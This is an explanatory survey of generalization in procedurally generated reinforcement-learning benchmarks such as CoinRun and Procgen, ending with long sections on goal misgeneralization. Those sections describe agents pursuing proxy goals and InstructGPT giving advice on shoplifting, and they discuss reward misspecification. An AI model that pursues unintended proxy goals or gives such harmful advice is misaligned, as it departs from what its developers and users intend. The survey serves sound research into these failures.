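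In CoinRun, the agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Stationary and moving obstacles lie in between, and touching one kills the character. The coin is the only reward and always has the same value. An episode ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. At each step the agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel color image centered on the character.

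### From a seed to a level

The CoinRun generator builds each level from a seed, which fully determines a series of seemingly random choices. The first is the difficulty, from 1 to 3, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2³² possible seeds, or about 4.3 billion.

Several other games use mazes made with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts from a grid with walls around every cell. The algorithm goes through the walls in random order and removes each one that separates two areas not yet connected. In the finished maze, exactly one route links any two cells.

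In Procgen, a later suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun, researchers keep the training and test seeds apart by setting the first level and the number of levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the usual procedure. Training uses the 200 levels from 0 to 199. Testing starts at level 200 with the number of levels set to zero, which means no limit.

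The standard test measures how much an agent has overfitted to a finite number of levels. An agent may see hundreds of millions of images during training, but if they all come from 100 levels, it has only 100 independent examples of what a level can look like. The training and test levels come from the same generator, so the distribution does not change, and the test is more like CIFAR-10's ordinary test set than like the new hospital in Camelyon17.

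Test levels share any feature common to all the levels the generator makes. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that has only learned to reach that end will do just as well on held-out levels. This flaw shows up only if the game is modified to put the coin somewhere else.

### How many levels CoinRun agents need

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on nine sets of levels. Eight sets had between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth was unlimited, so nearly every episode used a new level. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and the agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million levels in that time. The researchers then tested the agents zero-shot, meaning with no training on the test levels. They averaged each result over 10,000 episodes and repeated the whole experiment five times with new training sets.

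The table gives scores out of 100. The coin is the only reward, so a score is in effect the percentage of levels on which the agent got it. Nature-CNN is a small network with three convolutional layers, and IMPALA-CNN is a deeper one.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
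| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved almost all of them but only two-thirds of new ones. The generalization gap is the score on training levels minus the score on held-out levels. For the small network, the gap was 11.8 points with 4,000 training levels and 1.7 points with 16,000. Cobbe and colleagues describe the overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000.

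The deeper network needed far fewer training levels, and its gap at 4,000 levels was 1.8 points. At 500 levels, the two networks scored almost the same on the training levels, but the deeper one scored about ten points higher on new levels. Testing only on the training levels would have missed most of this difference. But with only 100 training levels, the deeper network had no advantage.

The small network's gap narrowed partly because its training score fell by about ten points. It apparently could not learn thousands of levels well in the available steps. But its score on new levels rose by more than 20 points, so it did generalize better.

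Some games require many more training levels before agents play new levels as well as the ones they trained on. In RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the 9 × 9 cells around it, agents trained on 16,000 mazes scored 99.2 on those mazes and 87.5 on new ones. The gap disappeared only at about 128,000 mazes. In CoinRun-Platforms, the character must find several coins scattered across a larger level. Agents trained for 2 billion steps on 100 of these levels averaged a return of 14.0 on them and 2.2 on new ones.

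### Regularization and added randomness

Researchers who tested agents on their training levels had little reason to use techniques that prevent overfitting, because these have no visible benefit without a generalization gap. Cobbe and colleagues tried several on CoinRun agents with 500 training levels:

- An L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, noticeably reduced the gap.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also reduced it, but by less.
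- Data augmentation improved scores on new levels. The researchers covered parts of each image with rectangles of random sizes and colors.
- Batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values using statistics from a batch of data, gave a significant improvement too.

Combining the L2 penalty, augmentation and batch normalization was only slightly better than using one of them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the three may address similar causes of poor generalization.

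Adding randomness during training helped more than any of these techniques. In one experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In another, they increased PPO's entropy bonus, which encourages the agent to spread its probability over several actions. The two changes improved generalization by similar amounts. This may be because a memorized series of moves stops working when random actions push the character off course, so the agent has to learn to respond to what is on the screen.

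The comparison with the other techniques is not completely even, because agents with added randomness trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with the L2 penalty. Cobbe and colleagues also had little success combining randomness with other techniques, and could not explain why. They expected the benefit of added randomness to vary widely between games and to be smaller in games that are already very random.

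### Procgen's 16 games

CoinRun is only one game, and results from it might not hold for others. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) therefore introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. All its games use small color images and the same set of 15 actions, so researchers can use one training program for the whole suite. In StarPilot the agent shoots enemies while dodging their fire, and in Miner it digs for diamonds without letting a boulder fall on it. Heist is a maze in which the agent collects colored keys to open matching locks and reach a gem. The Procgen version of CoinRun is harder than the original because the image no longer includes the character's velocity.

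Each game has two difficulty settings. Individual levels still vary widely in difficulty within each setting.

| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 500 | 200 |
| Training steps | 200 million | 25 million |
| Approximate GPU time per game | 24 hours | 3 hours |

To find out how many levels agents need to generalize, Cobbe and colleagues trained them on sets of 100 to 100,000 hard levels. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to small sets, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between performance on training levels and new ones. The researchers recommend 500 levels for routine tests because agents begin to generalize at around that number, and running the full range of training sets takes too much compute. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the post that announced the suite, states that agents need 500 to 1,000 training levels in each of the 16 games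 before they can generalize to new ones.

Cobbe and colleagues also tested larger versions of the IMPALA network, with two and four times as many channels and so roughly four and 16 times as many weights. The larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels. The small Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn, although it had done reasonably well on the original CoinRun.

### Why training scores can rise with more levels

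In supervised learning, training accuracy tends to fall as the training set grows, because a larger set is usually harder to fit. In many Procgen games, training scores instead rise once the number of training levels passes a certain point. The same thing happened earlier in CoinRun-Platforms, where agents' average return on their training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels.

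Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. An agent learns little from a level until it finds a reward there, and on a hard level it may never find one by chance. On easier levels it can learn skills, such as jumping between platforms, that can help it reach the reward on harder levels. A larger training set has more levels of intermediate difficulty. With a small set, the agent can probably do well by memorizing each level, which would explain why the score starts high and falls before it rises.

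An experiment with single levels supports part of this explanation. In eight of the games, the researchers picked one difficult level where random play was extremely unlikely to find any reward. PPO agents trained only on that level for 200 million steps averaged zero return in all eight games. Because the researchers chose these extreme cases by hand, the experiment does not show how much the curriculum contributes in an ordinary training set.

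### Training on a fixed sequence of levels

Agents in the Atari games, for many years the standard benchmark, repeatedly encounter nearly identical situations. Cobbe and colleagues imitated this by training Procgen agents on a fixed sequence of easy levels. Every episode began on the same level, and an agent that completed it moved on to the same second level, and so on until it failed. They tested the agents on a randomly chosen sequence of levels.

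In most games, agents became competent on the first several training levels, and their returns rose as they got further through the sequence, though they rarely got past the twentieth level. The training scores alone looked like real progress, but tests on random sequences showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

An agent that rarely gets past level 20 has in effect trained on about 20 levels, and it has played the first level in every episode but the later ones much less often. This is less variety than in the smallest CoinRun training set, which had 100 levels that the agent met equally often. The experiment does not prove that Atari agents only memorize, because Atari games may vary more within an episode than a short sequence of Procgen levels does. But a rising score on fixed levels does not rule out memorization.

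### Normalized return

The highest possible return is 10 in Heist but about 64 in StarPilot on the easy setting, so an average of raw returns would mostly reflect the games with large rewards. Cobbe and colleagues therefore convert each game's average return R to a common scale:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min is roughly the return of an agent trained without seeing the screen. For most games, R_max is the highest possible return. In three games, the researchers estimated it by generating many levels and averaging the maximum reward available in each. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they used the return of PPO agents trained for 8 billion steps. The suite's score is the mean of the normalized returns.

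In CoinRun, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10. The coin is worth 10, so an R_min of 5 means that even an agent that cannot see gets the coin on about half the levels. An agent that gets it on 80% of levels has a return of 8 and a normalized return of (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6. A generalization gap of one point in raw return is 0.2 after normalization in CoinRun, but only about 0.016 in easy StarPilot.

Normalization makes gaps easier to compare between games, but a small gap doesn't always mean that agents generalize well. Cobbe and colleagues note that in some games the gap is small only because agents do badly on both training and test levels.

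### Comparing the gap with random play

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) proposes comparing the training and test returns with a random floor, the return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random on the same levels. For each of eight games, Keshari trained six PPO agents, three for each of two network designs. The agents trained for 8 million steps on 200 easy levels and were tested on 100 others.

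Keshari also compared sampling actions from the policy's probabilities during a test, as in training, with the greedy rule of always taking the most likely action. The table gives average returns on held-out levels.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
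| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, with the same networks and levels, the agents' return was about five times the floor when they sampled actions, but below the floor when they always took the most likely one. In FruitBot, always taking the most likely action gave higher returns than sampling for all six agents. The two rules gave similar results in StarPilot, where the agents were least uncertain about which action to take.

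A greedy agent may score below random play because it gets stuck. If its most likely action is to walk into a wall, nothing changes and it repeats the action, while a random agent eventually moves away. Keshari considers this explanation plausible but did not isolate it as the cause.

Another possible cause is that several Procgen actions do the same thing. In Miner, three of the 15 actions move the character left. If each has a probability of 15% and moving up has 25%, the greedy rule moves up, even though the total probability of moving left is 45%. Keshari tested this explanation by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most likely one. This changed the type of action on 38% of the steps in Miner but did not raise the return, which makes the first explanation more likely. However, the test was imperfect because some actions have the same effect only in certain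 situations.

### When a small gap is misleading

The reward in Heist is either 0 or 10, so a return of 2.88 means the agents solved about 29% of the held-out levels when they sampled actions. Random play solved about 32%, and Keshari found no statistically reliable difference between the two. With the greedy rule, the agents solved only about 5%.

The generalization gap in Heist was 1.54 with sampled actions and 0.71 with the greedy rule. The smaller gap isn't evidence of better generalization, because the greedy agents did badly on both the training and held-out levels. Their returns were 1.16 on the training levels and 0.45 on the held-out levels, while random play got 3.54 and 3.15.

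After 25 million training steps, agents had clearly learned something about Heist's training levels, where their sampled return was 6.94. On held-out levels it was 3.00, no better than random play. These agents also trained on 256 copies of the game at once instead of 16, so the longer training may not be the only reason for the change.

In CoinRun, Keshari's agents had returns of 5.74 on training levels and 5.72 on held-out levels. The gap was probably this small because the agents had not learned enough to overfit. They solved about 57% of new levels, not much more than the 50% that an agent can solve without seeing the screen. The original CoinRun agents, which trained for much longer on 100 levels, had a gap of about 33 percentage points.

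The random floor is also a low standard. In CoinRun it is 3.28, well below the R_min of 5 used for normalization. In Dodgeball, the agents' sampled return of 1.09 was clearly above the floor of 0.47 but below the R_min of 1.5. Keshari acknowledges that scoring above the floor only means doing better than chance. The floor is most useful for identifying results that should not count as generalization.

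### How published code tests agents

Keshari examined the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled actions when testing PPO or similar agents. In nine, the test code did not explicitly set a rule for choosing actions, so sampling was the default or carried over from training. Six reported a running average of returns collected during training, which mixes several versions of the policy instead of measuring the final one.

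All the projects used the same procedure for training and held-out levels, so the gaps they report compare scores measured in the same way. Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong. However, not every paper samples actions. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), which covers all 16 games, uses the most likely action and plays each of the 200 training levels once. Its scores measure how well agents learned those levels and are not comparable with sampled returns on new levels.

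The choice of test levels can also affect whether a difference looks statistically significant. Procgen selects these levels at random unless the researcher fixes that choice too. Keshari compared the two network designs on Heist using three random selections of levels. The p-value for the held-out return (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the designs were equally good) ranged from 0.028 to 0.27.

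Keshari's study has one author and covers half of the Procgen games and a single training algorithm. Its agents were also weak, with a mean normalized return of 0.19 on held-out levels, partly because of the small training budget. The choice of action rule would probably matter less for agents with more decisive policies, as in StarPilot. The result for Heist seems more robust, because it persisted at 25 million steps. Keshari also points out that the agents in the original Procgen paper ended with a held-out return of around 2 on easy Heist, as read from a graph, which is no better than random play.

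### The 2020 competition

A competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 tested many methods under the same conditions. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty et al., 2021) describes the rules and results. Participants submitted their training code, and the organizers ran it on the 16 public games and four new games hidden from participants. Agents could train for up to 8 million steps per game. In the generalization track, agents trained on 200 levels, and the organizers tested them on 1,000 randomly chosen levels. A total of 545 people registered, and ten teams reached the final.

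The winning team, TRI, had a mean normalized return of 0.61 in the generalization track, compared with 0.20 for the organizers' PPO baseline. In a separate track with unlimited training levels, TRI scored 0.77 and the baseline 0.37. Each final score was the best of three trials, so all the results are somewhat higher than a typical run would produce.

TRI randomly shifted the training images and used phasic policy gradient, an extension of PPO that partly separates learning the policy from learning to predict returns. The second-place team, MSRL, scored 0.53 using ordinary PPO with an L2 penalty and extensive tuning, including changes to the size of the network. Its improvement over the baseline was about 80% as large as TRI's. As with ERM on DomainBed, a well-tuned standard method could compete with more complicated ones.

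Keshari's agents had the same number of training steps and levels as agents in the competition, and their average of 0.19 is close to the competition baseline's 0.20. The two averages cover different games, so the comparison is rough, but TRI's result suggests that much better agents are possible with this many steps and levels.

One team, Gamma, had already seen agents get stuck when they always took the most likely action. If a wrong action left the game in the same state, the agent kept repeating it. When agents sampled their actions instead, random actions often killed the character. The team therefore used temperature scaling with a temperature below 1, which gives the most likely actions more probability but still leaves some for the others. According to Mohanty and colleagues, this improved Gamma's scores in every game.

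### Recent Procgen results

Recent Procgen results are hard to rank because researchers use different games, difficulty settings and training data. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on 500 hard levels in four games, adding a penalty that encourages the policy network to respond to input changes in a simple way.

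To calculate the penalty, they take two inputs x₁ and x₂ and blend them as αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂. They let α run from 0 to 1 and fit the network's output along the way with a sum of polynomials of increasing degree. If c_k is the weight of the polynomial of degree k, the penalty is

Σₖ k · |c_k|

An output that changes linearly has a low penalty because it needs only degrees 0 and 1. The penalty is higher when the output repeatedly rises and falls, which requires higher degrees and may happen when a network has memorized individual situations.

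With the penalty, agents reached higher returns on new levels in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and learned faster in Jumper. The experiment had three runs per game and compared the method only with ordinary PPO. It provides some evidence that simpler policies generalize better, but does not show that the method is the best available for Procgen.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses Procgen to test agents that learn from a world model, which is a network trained to predict what will happen in a game. For each game, the world model learns from 1 million steps recorded on 200 levels, played by fully trained agents, partly trained agents and agents acting at random. The researchers then test the agents on unseen levels of the real game. An agent can fail because its policy has overfitted or because the world model's predictions were wrong, so a low score is harder to interpret than in the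 standard test.

### Generated buildings

Newer generated environments include tasks outside video games and shifts that the standard Procgen test does not cover. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) introduced 6,000 simulated buildings in which agents control heating, ventilation and air conditioning. There are 1,000 buildings of each of six types, from houses to medium-sized offices. The generators vary features such as size and insulation, and the simulator calculates how the temperature responds to the agent's actions.

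The benchmark has four kinds of test:

- The reward changes while the building stays the same. For example, the agent may have to start saving energy as well as keeping people comfortable.
- The building's dynamics change because of a different climate, size or level of insulation.
- The available controls change. An agent trained to adjust only the airflow may also have to control the temperature of the supplied air.
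- The type of building changes, so an agent trained on shops may have to control an office with different sensors and equipment.

Taboga and colleagues tested the effect of changing dynamics on agents that had to keep a house at a constant temperature. They trained 100 specialist agents, one for each test house, and general agents that moved to a different training house after every episode. Some of the general agents also received information such as the house's floor area and year of construction.

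The specialists did best by a substantial margin. General agents with information about the house came closer to the specialists than those without it. Both kinds of general agent usually kept the temperature near the target but failed badly in a few of the 100 test houses, while the specialists performed consistently. The training and test houses came from the same generator, so this experiment resembles the standard Procgen test, whereas the tests that change the reward, the controls or the type of building involve a deliberate shift.

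## Agents that play well but pursue the wrong goal

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so testing on them cannot show whether an agent has learned to get the coin or just to reach the end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. In videos of a later replication, on the website *Goal Misgeneralization*, the character dodges monsters and obstacles but misses the coin, and time runs out with no reward.

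Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues a different goal. The intended goal is the one the reward function expresses, in this case getting the coin. The agent appears to pursue a proxy that correlated with the intended goal in training. In a capability failure, the agent instead stops acting competently. They illustrate this in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the images.

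They trained their agents with PPO for 200 million steps, usually on 100,000 levels. That is about ten times as many as agents needed to close the generalization gap in Procgen, so a shortage of levels is unlikely to explain the failure. The training levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin. Three other experiments used modified versions of Procgen's maze games:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agents did |
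|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, usually missing the coin |
| Maze I | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze II | Yellow line in a random place | Yellow gem and red line | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected keys they did not need |

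### Random coins in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and a larger share reduced it further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) had described an early version of the experiment. One reader, Adam Shimi, noted that the 2% had cut the failure rate to about a third.

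In Waterbirds, by comparison, ordinary training still produced many errors even though about 5% of the images broke the usual pattern. A network can memorize the labels of those 240 images, but an agent would have more trouble memorizing the coin's position in 2,000 levels. This may be why a smaller share of exceptions helped more in CoinRun, though the experiment does not test this.

Shimi also noticed that agents trained with more random coins died or got stuck more often. He suggested that they might have learned that running right was not enough, without becoming good at the more complicated task.

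An agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would get it. Even the worst agents, which had trained only with coins at the end, got the coin more often than this estimate, so the coin seems to have had some influence on them.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found little sign that the coin influenced their agent. It got almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. They used a different training algorithm, a network with memory and nearly 100 million training levels, and any of these might explain why their result differed. In both experiments, the goal of reaching the end of the level explains most of what the agents did.

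Shah and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random point in the rightmost 20% of the level. These agents learned to get coins anywhere in the level, including places where they had never seen one in training.

### Corners and colors

In Maze I, the agent controls a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese, and every maze has a different layout. Agents trained with the cheese in the upper right corner still went there when the cheese was somewhere else. Running right in CoinRun might be little more than a habit, but reaching the corner in Maze I requires the agent to find a new route each time.

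Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, and enlarged the region in successive experiments. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese.

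This result contrasts with CoinRun, where a few exceptions prevented most failures. One possible reason is that the exceptional 2% of coins could be anywhere in the level, while the cheese stayed near the corner, so going to the corner first was still a good strategy. But this does not explain why Shah and colleagues' agents generalized so well from coins near the end. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates whether researchers can predict such outcomes from an agent's training.

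In Maze II, the agent was rewarded during training for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so it couldn't use position as a clue. In testing, the maze had a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the color or the shape of the original target. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The agent also preferred color in the 2021 version, where the training target was a yellow gem and it almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem in testing.

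Nothing in Maze II makes it wrong for the agent to choose by color. Langosco and colleagues count the result as goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. The experiment is better evidence that training can lead an agent to favor one goal over another when its designers have not specified which they want.

### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues adapted Keys and Chests from Procgen's Heist. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the main difficulty and almost every key was worth having. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

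The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The game displays the keys an agent holds in the top right corner of the screen, and sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures while chests remained unopened.

Collecting spare keys usually reduces an agent's reward only slightly. The training algorithm multiplies rewards by 0.999 for each step of delay, so an agent that wastes 100 steps before opening a chest loses about 10% of that chest's value. It loses much more if it chases the pictures and never opens the chest. Keys and Chests is therefore less clear-cut than CoinRun, where running past the coin usually means no reward at all.

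Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Shimi proposed describing it as collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. Both descriptions fit much of the same behavior, but they would differ in a level with an endless supply of keys, where an agent following Shimi's version would never get to the chests.

A flawed reward function can cause a similar failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an older experiment with Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because its reward function, learned from data, rewarded it for being there. In Keys and Chests, the reward function was correct, and keys never earned a reward by themselves.

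### The actor and the critic

PPO trains an agent's actor and critic together. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic estimates the value of the current state, meaning the return the agent can expect from that point on. PPO compares this estimate with the actual return. In the CoinRun agents, the actor and critic share most of the network but have separate outputs. The critic has no role in choosing actions after training.

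Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its estimates for 950 images from different parts of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also measured how sensitive the estimates were to each part of the image. The wall at the end mattered at least as much as the coin, although this method could not rule out some effect of the coin.

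They then let the character walk through the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin would normally be, but the agent walked through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. If the actor had learned the same goal as the critic, the agent should have stopped just before the wall or come back.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value being at the wall, and that neither had learned to get the coin. The disagreement is understandable because reaching the coin ended every successful training episode, so the actor never learned what to do after arriving at the wall. Moving right had always been useful until then. The space beyond the wall was also new to the critic, so its low estimates there may not be meaningful.

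The disagreement shows that improving the critic might not be enough, because an actor could still learn the wrong goal even if the critic learned the right one. It also makes the usual description of the result slightly inaccurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the CoinRun agent as an example of goal misgeneralization and describes it as going to the coin's original location. This description is closer to what the critic valued. The actor, which controlled the character, went straight past that location when it could.

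Examining the agent on ordinary levels could have been misleading. *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study by Hilton and colleagues, had found signs that a CoinRun agent's critic gave positive value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco used the same tools on levels with the coin in other places, the critic generally no longer gave it positive value. Hilton pointed out in a comment that the agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so the coin's position was not the only change.

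### A formal definition

Calling the failure goal misgeneralization requires some way to tell purposeful behavior from behavior that has broken down. Langosco and colleagues define the difference by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, which is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. One explanation is that an agent was pursuing some goal. The other is that a device was following a fixed rule for responding to what it observed. The probabilities of the trajectory under these explanations are

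p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here R is a reward function that represents a possible goal, d is a possible device, and η is the probability assigned to each goal or device before seeing the trajectory. The sums average over all the goals or devices considered. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

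The same quantities can indicate which goal the agent is pursuing. Given the trajectory τ, the probability of goal R is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R). For example, if two goals were equally likely at first and the trajectory is 50 times as probable under one of them, that goal is now 50 times as likely as the other.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20 × 20 grid. Each goal was to reach a particular square, and they modeled an agent as heading for its square but sometimes moving at random. A device could see only what was directly in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square. The researchers then generated four kinds of trajectory:

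- In-distribution behavior takes the shortest path to the goal in its usual place.
- Goal misgeneralization takes the shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved.
- Capability failure moves at random for 50 steps from a new starting point, unless it happens to cross the familiar path, which it then follows.
- Robust behavior takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is.

The probabilities are tiny, so the researchers report their negative logarithms, where a lower number means a better explanation. If agents and devices are equally likely in advance, and A and D are the negative logarithms for the two explanations, the probability that an agent produced the trajectory is

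1 / (1 + exp(A − D))

| Behavior | A (agent) | D (device) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | > 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | > 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.05 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | > 0.9999 |

For goal misgeneralization, A − D is −15.9, so the agent explanation is about 8 million times as likely as the device explanation. For the capability failure, A − D is 3, so the probability of an agent is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.047. Langosco and colleagues report 0.0674, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.6. Rounding in the values of 72 and 69 could account for the discrepancy.

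A sequence of 50 random choices among four directions has a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3. The device explanation, at 69, therefore does about as well as assuming that every move was random, and assuming a goal does not improve on it.

The definition correctly classified all four kinds of behavior. However, hand-written rules produced these trajectories, so the test does not show that the definition would work on the behavior of trained networks. The classification also depends on which goals and devices the sums include.

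Applying the definition to CoinRun would be much harder. A grid has one possible goal for each square, but a video game has a vast number of possible reward functions, with no obvious way to assign probabilities to them. One could calculate p(τ | R) by training an agent on each possible reward function R and measuring how often it produces the trajectory τ, but Langosco and colleagues describe this as intractable. They also note that systems made of several agents are hard to classify as either agents or devices. In the video games, they identified goals by watching the agents and testing plausible alternatives.

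*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more practical check. It specifies a proxy goal, then calculates the return the agent would have received if the proxy had been the reward. The check uses distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can reduce the return on the intended goal. A low intended return with a high proxy return indicates goal misgeneralization, while low returns on both suggest a capability failure. The check works for large games, but researchers have to guess the proxy first.

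### Examples beyond Procgen

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more broadly, so that it applies to any learning system. A model is capable of a task if people can quickly get it to do the task well, perhaps with a better prompt or a little extra training. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already achieves the goal well without such help. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new situation, the model is capable of the intended task but its behavior is consistent with a different goal.

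Shah and colleagues' definition adds a condition to Langosco and colleagues'. If the CoinRun agent cannot recognize a coin in the middle of a level, it would satisfy Langosco and colleagues' definition, but it would satisfy Shah and colleagues' only if it could also learn quickly to get such coins. The experiment with 2% random coins does not settle whether it could, because those agents had random coins from the start of training.

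In Monster Gridworld, the agent gets +1 for an apple and −1 when a monster catches it, and it can collect shields that destroy monsters. Researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are valuable, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had often been in situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent.

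In Tree Gridworld, the agent never stops learning. It gets a reward of +1 for each tree it chops down, and new trees appear more slowly when fewer are left. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. As the agent got better at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment. Reward stayed near zero for a long time before the agent learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the lowest growth rate to zero, the trees never returned.

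Another example is an existing agent that had learned to visit several locations in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the locations in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and did worse than an agent acting at random, even though it could observe its negative rewards. Following the expert had earned no reward in itself, but part of the agent's training had been to predict the expert's position, which may have contributed to this result. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure.

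Shah and colleagues studied Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of simple sums such as x + y − 3, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. Gopher handled new sums with one or three unknowns correctly. When a sum had no unknowns, it often asked for a number that was already there. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked what 6 was before answering 8. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering.

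They are less certain about InstructGPT, a model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training may have taught it to give informative answers even when they were harmful. But its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the advice might have earned a high reward. In that case the reward was wrong, a problem known as specification gaming or reward misspecification. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the study, proposes asking what the raters would have thought of a polite refusal. If they would have preferred it, the advice is goal misgeneralization.

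The post also explains how much work the examples took. In early versions of Monster Gridworld, the agent learned to run away instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. The Gopher example worked immediately, but several other attempts with language models failed. In one, the researchers expected a model that had summarized news articles to invent facts when it summarized essays. It sometimes did, but its behavior was too erratic to suggest a consistent goal. The published examples show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the examples provide little evidence of how often it does.

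### Did training specify the goal?

Arguably, the CoinRun agent made no mistake. It learned one of two goals that fit its training equally well, and the designers failed to provide examples that would distinguish the two.

Shah and colleagues largely accept this account. They think goal misgeneralization arises because the training feedback is correct but consistent with more than one goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the condition formally. Two goals are ambiguous if they have the same optimal policies in every training situation. If there is also a new situation where every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal does very badly on the intended one, a capable agent with the unintended goal can pass every training test and fail in the new situation. The proof shows that such an agent exists, but it assumes that training may produce any capable agent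 that fits the training feedback, so it does not show how likely the failure is in practice.

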